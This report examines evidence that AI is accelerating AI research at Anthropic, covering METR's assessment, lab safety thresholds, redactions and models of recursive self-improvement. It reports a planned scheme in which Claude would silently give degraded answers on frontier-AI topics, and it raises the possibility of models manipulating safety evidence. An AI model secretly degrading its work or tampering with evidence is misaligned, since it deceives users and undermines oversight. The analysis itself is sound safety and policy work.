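METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the pace of progress itself. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

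Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

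The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

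Analysts can measure acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

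The range is so wide because ability has no natural unit. For example, one model might answer only easy questions, the next might also answer medium ones, and a third might answer hard ones as well. Progress was steady if the step from medium to hard is the same size as the step from easy to medium, but the pace of progress doubled if it is twice as big. The models' answers don't fully determine the size of these steps, so the analyst has to assume how difficulty is spread across the tasks. The newest models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard questions to compare them on.

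When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores the misleading ones.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

More compute could also make models improve faster, but METR is confident that it did not cause this acceleration. The earlier trend already included steady growth in compute, so that growth would have had to speed up a great deal to explain the change. Suppose a lab's training compute triples each year and better methods make that compute three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. To double the pace, the lab would need two ninefold gains in one year, or 81-fold growth. If its methods improved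 no faster than before, its compute would have to grow 27-fold. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, and such a surge would be obvious in them.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It called the judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

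AI was mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Do the estimates of uplift and acceleration fit together?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve algorithms, but progress also comes from growth in training compute, which their work doesn't speed up. In the example above, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, so tripling the rate of improvement requires more than three times the labour.

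A formula from Greenblatt, which Kwa also uses, makes the second step exact. If labour becomes L times as fast while compute for experiments stays on its old course, algorithmic progress speeds up by L^0.55. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, the acceleration is:

(1 + L^0.55) / 2

The table applies these formulas to the estimates of uplift. The comparison is rough because the estimates don't all measure quite the same thing.

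| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Kwa's central estimate, second quarter | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

By these formulas, an acceleration of 2 requires an uplift of about 7.4. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, makes similar assumptions and gets an uplift of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving ones that take more work. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported.

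The match with the Slack polls is weak support, since people are bad at judging their own speed and an emoji vote is an especially imprecise way to ask. Kwa's more careful estimate would imply an acceleration of only about 1.3, the bottom of the range that METR said would not surprise it. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October and Kwa counted only their help with code. But if an uplift of 7 or more were implausible, that would be a reason to think that METR's central estimate is too high or that AI caused less of the acceleration.

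The formulas also explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress while its staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Those claims would be hard to reconcile only if an increase in labour productivity sped up progress by the same factor.

### What can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

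The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can read METR's methods, examine its graph of AECI scores and see how much the result changes under different assumptions. Public ECI scores allow a rough comparison for the models Anthropic has released. But outsiders can't check the internal scores against the original tests or follow the argument for attributing 80 percent to AI. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

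Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a list of the methods that worked best would help its competitors. The redactions also suit the company's business interests, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged when he called the details commercially sensitive. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

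METR disclosed several facts that bear on how far to trust its work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

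In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2.

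### Have public models sped up too?

Progress in public models sped up well before AI agents could do much research. The best score on the public ECI rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each measure with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They then repeatedly hid the later data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

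Progress had clearly accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also fit well, so the data can't determine the exact rate.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and labs have not concentrated on that setting in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which would make an acceleration harder to detect. But the evidence of acceleration comes from mathematics and programming, where labs can check answers automatically, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is limited in the same way.

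This earlier acceleration suggests a different explanation for Anthropic's. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but show a similar one in late 2025, even in the public scores. So two companies each doubled their speed once, at different times, rather than the whole field doubling its speed twice. Anthropic's change might be the delayed benefit of large-scale training for reasoning.

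This argument fits the public data well. It could also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers, since OpenAI had already sped up during much of the earlier period. METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. A new training method could have started the acceleration and AI could have kept it going.

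Combining companies' revenue can be similarly misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of the total.

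### Lasting acceleration or a single jump?

One unusually good model can make progress look faster for a while. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, belonged to a new family of models larger than Opus. Anthropic reported that it scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend line, or about five months ahead of schedule. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above that line. We would expect this pattern if Mythos was a single jump and research had not sped up.

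A one-time jump in scores and a lasting acceleration look alike at first but differ over time. Suppose a model family's scores used to rise by 15 points a year. With a single jump of 6 points, they would rise by 21 points in the first year, 1.4 times the old gain, but by only 36 points over two years, 1.2 times the old gain. If the rate itself rose to 29 points a year, they would rise by 58 points over two years, and the ratio would stay at about 1.9. The best evidence for distinguishing the two therefore comes from the models that follow the jump.

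The public can examine fewer of those models. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but the recent internal models don't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after including them.

Internal models are also better evidence because METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could use it, whereas public data use the release date. If a company cut the wait between employee access and public release from four months to one, its next model would come out three months earlier. Public progress would seem to speed up even if the research had not. A longer wait would hide a real acceleration.

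There may have been both a jump and a lasting speedup. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and may be versions of them, in which case they add less new evidence than they seem to.

The old rate is uncertain as well. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes what followed look faster. METR's graph shows a new trend of about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an old rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.45.

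More models over the next year should show whether the faster pace lasts, but they may not show why. After OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, progress continued along a steeper straight line, and AI agents had little to do with it. A steeper straight line at Anthropic could also have little to do with AI agents. Or AI could be helping more and more while each discovery gets harder, as Cotra expects. Estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, together with records of how researchers found each improvement, would help much more in telling these explanations apart. METR saw such estimates, but Anthropic removed them from the public report.

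## What do the labs' safety policies say about self-improvement?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a capability threshold for AI R&D, a level of ability at which their safety policies call for more precautions. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. At that point, its policy calls for more monitoring, security research and outside review, but doesn't automatically require a pause.

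### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since July 8 covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses this ability only in AI R&D, which it finds easier to assess than the other fields. Faster AI progress could also make every other danger in the policy arrive sooner, including AI help with biological weapons.

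Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
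- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The earlier rate is the higher of two figures: the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Using the higher figure stops a slow period from making the threshold easier to reach. On METR's graph, Anthropic's scores rose by about 29 points a year. If the company's fastest earlier pace was 20 points a year, the threshold would be 40. METR got its estimate of 1.9 by comparing the new pace with the whole trend before October 2025, so the estimate is close to the threshold only if that trend was about as fast as Anthropic's fastest pace without much help from AI.

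Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly since introducing it in October 2024. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI contributes a lot but overall progress doesn't speed up. For example, AI might double the pace of progress when it would otherwise have fallen by half. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but admits that it has struggled to turn this into a workable test.

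Anthropic's July revision of the threshold made little difference to what followed, because the company's progress was speeding up. The revision did rule out one way of crossing the threshold, though, and a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold it is close to reaching.

### What the other labs measure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an AI self-improvement category with two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise this if an AI was a better research scientist than any human, or if a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

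A doubling of the pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. It is unclear from the job titles whether the research intern that OpenAI announced in September would count as "High". An intern sounds more junior than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a skilled researcher days.

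The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, but the company gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

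Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither of those versions set a threshold for AI R&D.

| Lab and threshold | What would meet it | Compared with | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all research staff, or probably helped to double the pace of progress | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and external review |
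| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer | 2024 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Fully automated AI R&D | 2024 | The same | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI makes progress substantially faster | Past rates, with no figure | Internal councils | Stronger security and a safety review |
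| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do all the work of any team improving AI | Cost of the human team | Internal councils | Still stronger security and a safety review |

All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level has the strictest consequence, but it applies only once AI can already do the research without people.

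### What happens at Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy used to include a stricter promise too, to halt a model's training at a certain level of ability if the company could not be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

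Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once it meets the AI R&D threshold, it plans to:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research on security
- keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models
- test Claude's alignment systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings
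- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes put together
- publish its progress and findings, subject to review by at least one independent outside party.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. That possibility already matters in practice, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment.

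Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development in only two situations. In one, it is clearly ahead and has good evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which some companies are careless, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

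### The August risk report

Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the August report ran to 186 pages. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the main public finding, that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain of this in the private version.

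METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of improvement, and models can speed up research enough to cross it while still being unable to cause a catastrophe. The danger is that much more capable models may arrive before the company has prepared for them.

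METR mainly objected to the public wording. It calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the public wording, though accurate as a central estimate, did not show how close the figure was to two. But METR did not claim that Anthropic's answer was wrong. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

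### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, mostly in documents for its planned stock-market listing.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
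| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the November 2 wording rested on internal estimates and expectations for future models. METR published its wider assessment three days later. Cotra compared that assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

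Anthropic did not go that far. In the second amendment, it attributed the decision to its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not to anything it had seen in current ones. This also explains how the threshold could be met one day after a system card said Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Zinner points out that the card covered one model, while the amendment was about where the company expected its research to go.

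Letting expectations count makes sense because a company that waited for proof would take its precautions late. Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind those scores is over, and the models may already be helping to build their successors.

But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had redacted the forecasts that METR saw. The announcement was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

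In the first amendment, Anthropic also addressed full RSI, writing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The July policy sets out what should happen when AI greatly speeds up research, but does not require people to remain involved.

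### Has Anthropic done what it promised?

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic has kept its promises, and some may remain hard to check. In the November 10 filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and wrote that further reports would follow. The policy sets no dates for most of the planned measures. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives more detail on such work, but its goals are "not hard commitments". The promise to do "moonshot" research is difficult to break, since almost any ambitious project would count. The promise to beat the bug-bounty participants is easier to test, if Anthropic publishes both sets of results.

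The next firm deadline is for Anthropic's next risk report, due by about mid-February 2027. If a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company.

Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic has now said that the company meets the threshold, but not that any current model does. Read literally, the policy might not yet require the full review process, and the promises to delay development might not apply either. But Anthropic also promises external review at the threshold in its list of planned measures, so skipping that review would be hard to defend.

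Outside review has so far depended largely on Anthropic's willingness to allow it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the misalignment review, but that it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's later review of the section on automated R&D, Anthropic had the same right to redact non-public information as in METR's wider assessment.

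### The hidden limits on Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict how much Claude could help others build frontier models. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 announced limits on requests about subjects such as pre-training, the software for large training runs and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said the reason was the models' growing ability to speed up their own development.

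The limits were to be invisible to users, unlike Claude's refusals of dangerous biology requests, which users can normally notice. Claude would have appeared to help while giving worse answers, because Anthropic would have altered the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or some of its weights. Willison (2026), who quoted the passage, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It soon walked the policy back after widespread outrage from researchers.

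The limits affected only a small share of traffic, but if an affected user's experiment failed, they could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had spoiled the code. The limits could also have misled anyone who used the public model to measure how good AI was at AI research, since it would have looked less capable than the version Anthropic used itself.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made the more basic objection that restricting everyone else would not stop the frontier from advancing, because Anthropic had the leading model and kept using it for frontier research. The restriction would only increase Anthropic's lead. Howard suggested that the leading lab should instead stop using its best model for such work while others kept access. His proposal would be hard to enforce, and competitors might quickly overtake the leader and face the same restriction. But he was right that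 the June limits did nothing about acceleration inside Anthropic, which is what the company's own threshold measures.

### Can a lab measure the threshold in time?

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR judged that the evidence did not support this conclusion. The survey had a small sample and imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

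METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By then it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an entire field. This kind of evidence arrives months after the company has started using a model, too late to help it decide whether to do so.

Tests of individual tasks could give an earlier answer, but models have been getting too capable for the tests. METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview were unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still found that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. Even a perfect task test would show only what a model can do, so it couldn't establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold by the second route, which depends on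 how fast the whole company is progressing.

Measurements of that pace are too imprecise to show when it has doubled. Anthropic's private August report put the acceleration just below 2. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, gave at least 1.5, and its card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. METR later estimated 1.9. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, but they differ from each other by more than most of them differ from the threshold of 2.

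Review also takes time. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. With a risk report every six months, it would make as much progress between reports as it previously made in a year.

To act in time, a lab has to act before it is sure. Anthropic's policy allows this by relying on expectations, but the company both makes the forecast and decides whether to believe it. The policy also mentions the option of adding earlier or easier thresholds that trigger milder precautions. For example, Anthropic could require closer monitoring once Claude leads a certain share of the company's research tasks. That share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and Anthropic can measure it without waiting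 for the next model. It could indicate that people are handing over work faster than they have learned to check it, though it wouldn't show how fast capabilities are improving.

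## Would improvement feed on itself or run into limits?

Better AI speeds up research, but research also gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Published estimates put these two effects too close to tell which is stronger. Even if the speedup is stronger, a shortage of chips for experiments could hold progress back.

### A model of software progress

Most attempts to answer the question use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let S be the quality of a lab's software, meaning how much it can get out of a given amount of compute. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

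growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably lower. If it is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast for the same effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

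While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. If AI does the research, better software also supplies more of it, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to:

S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

If λ is bigger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

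The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2, so r = 1.2 | λ = 0.8, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% less time | 15% more time |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain | Just under 3 years | About 10 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings, including the first | 7.7 times the first, or just under 4 years | No limit |

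A λ of 1.2 keeps the arithmetic simple but isn't realistic, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. An r of 1.2 could also come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Each doubling would take only 7 percent less time than the one before, and the whole series would last about seven and a half years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it accelerates.

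The accelerating case can't continue as the formula implies, because the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The twentieth doubling would take 13 days, while pre-training a single large model takes weeks or months. Some kinds of efficiency also have a ceiling. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that runs at 50 percent of a chip's potential can only get twice as fast. They expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI helps less with start to limit progress.

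A temporary spurt could still be very large. Even the slowing case in the table produces a 1,000-fold gain in a decade.

### Published estimates of r

Analysts can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate r from past growth. If software has been improving at a steady rate, rising research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In that case λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S, so:

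r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

If software becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, r is 1. If research effort only doubled, r would be about 1.6.

Forethought, the nonprofit that distinguished the software route from the two slower ones through chips, has published two of the best-known estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the first in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the second in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates progress after AI has automated the research and holds compute constant. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a piece for Epoch AI, looked at two areas of AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli compares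 these results with a new estimate:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several areas | — | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
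| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates share some weaknesses. Chess programs and image classifiers may not improve in the same way as frontier language models. Counts of lab staff include people who do no research and leave out academics whose ideas the labs use. If the number of those academics grew more slowly than the number of lab staff, for example, total research effort grew more slowly than the staff counts, and r is higher than estimated.

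Tadepalli calculates an r of 1.07. Each year, software became about 2.5 times as efficient and lab staff grew about 2.4-fold. The staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, but the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. Even a small mismatch between the periods could push r below 1.

All these estimates also come from research done almost entirely by people. They apply to research done by AI only if AI labour runs into the same diminishing returns.

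### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The growth rate of S is the harder of the two numbers to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, more than all the other inputs together. The main estimates differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
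| Compute to pre-train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
| Compute to run an open model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times |
| All software progress, in a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times |
| Progress across many benchmarks combined, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times |
| All software progress, in a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI | 10 times |

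The Rosetta Stone estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A sixfold gain means a lab could match last year's model with a sixth of the compute.

The figures differ partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of the tenfold figure, calls "algorithmic progress" a misnomer because it includes better data. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an even higher estimate, for how little compute later models need to match an existing ability. It notes that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would make the gain look bigger than it is.

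Another difficulty is that many methods help much more at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 2,700 to methods whose benefit depends on scale, such as the Transformer, and only a factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year, to methods whose benefit does not.

This matters because labs have so far kept increasing their training compute, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to work with roughly the compute that already exists. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a lab trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match it. The gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But at the smaller scale the lab used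 in 2025, the 2026 methods may give only a 2.5-fold gain.

Davidson thinks the real bias is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much, so a new method gets little extra credit from later growth. That is a reasonable guess, but even a modest correction could change the answer. If research effort tripled in the year of the example, the correction would cut r from 1.1 to 0.83.

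Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute Anthropic used.

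If so, some estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low. Analysts usually calculate it as the part of the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so if they overestimate how much compute recent models used, they attribute too little of the improvement to better methods.

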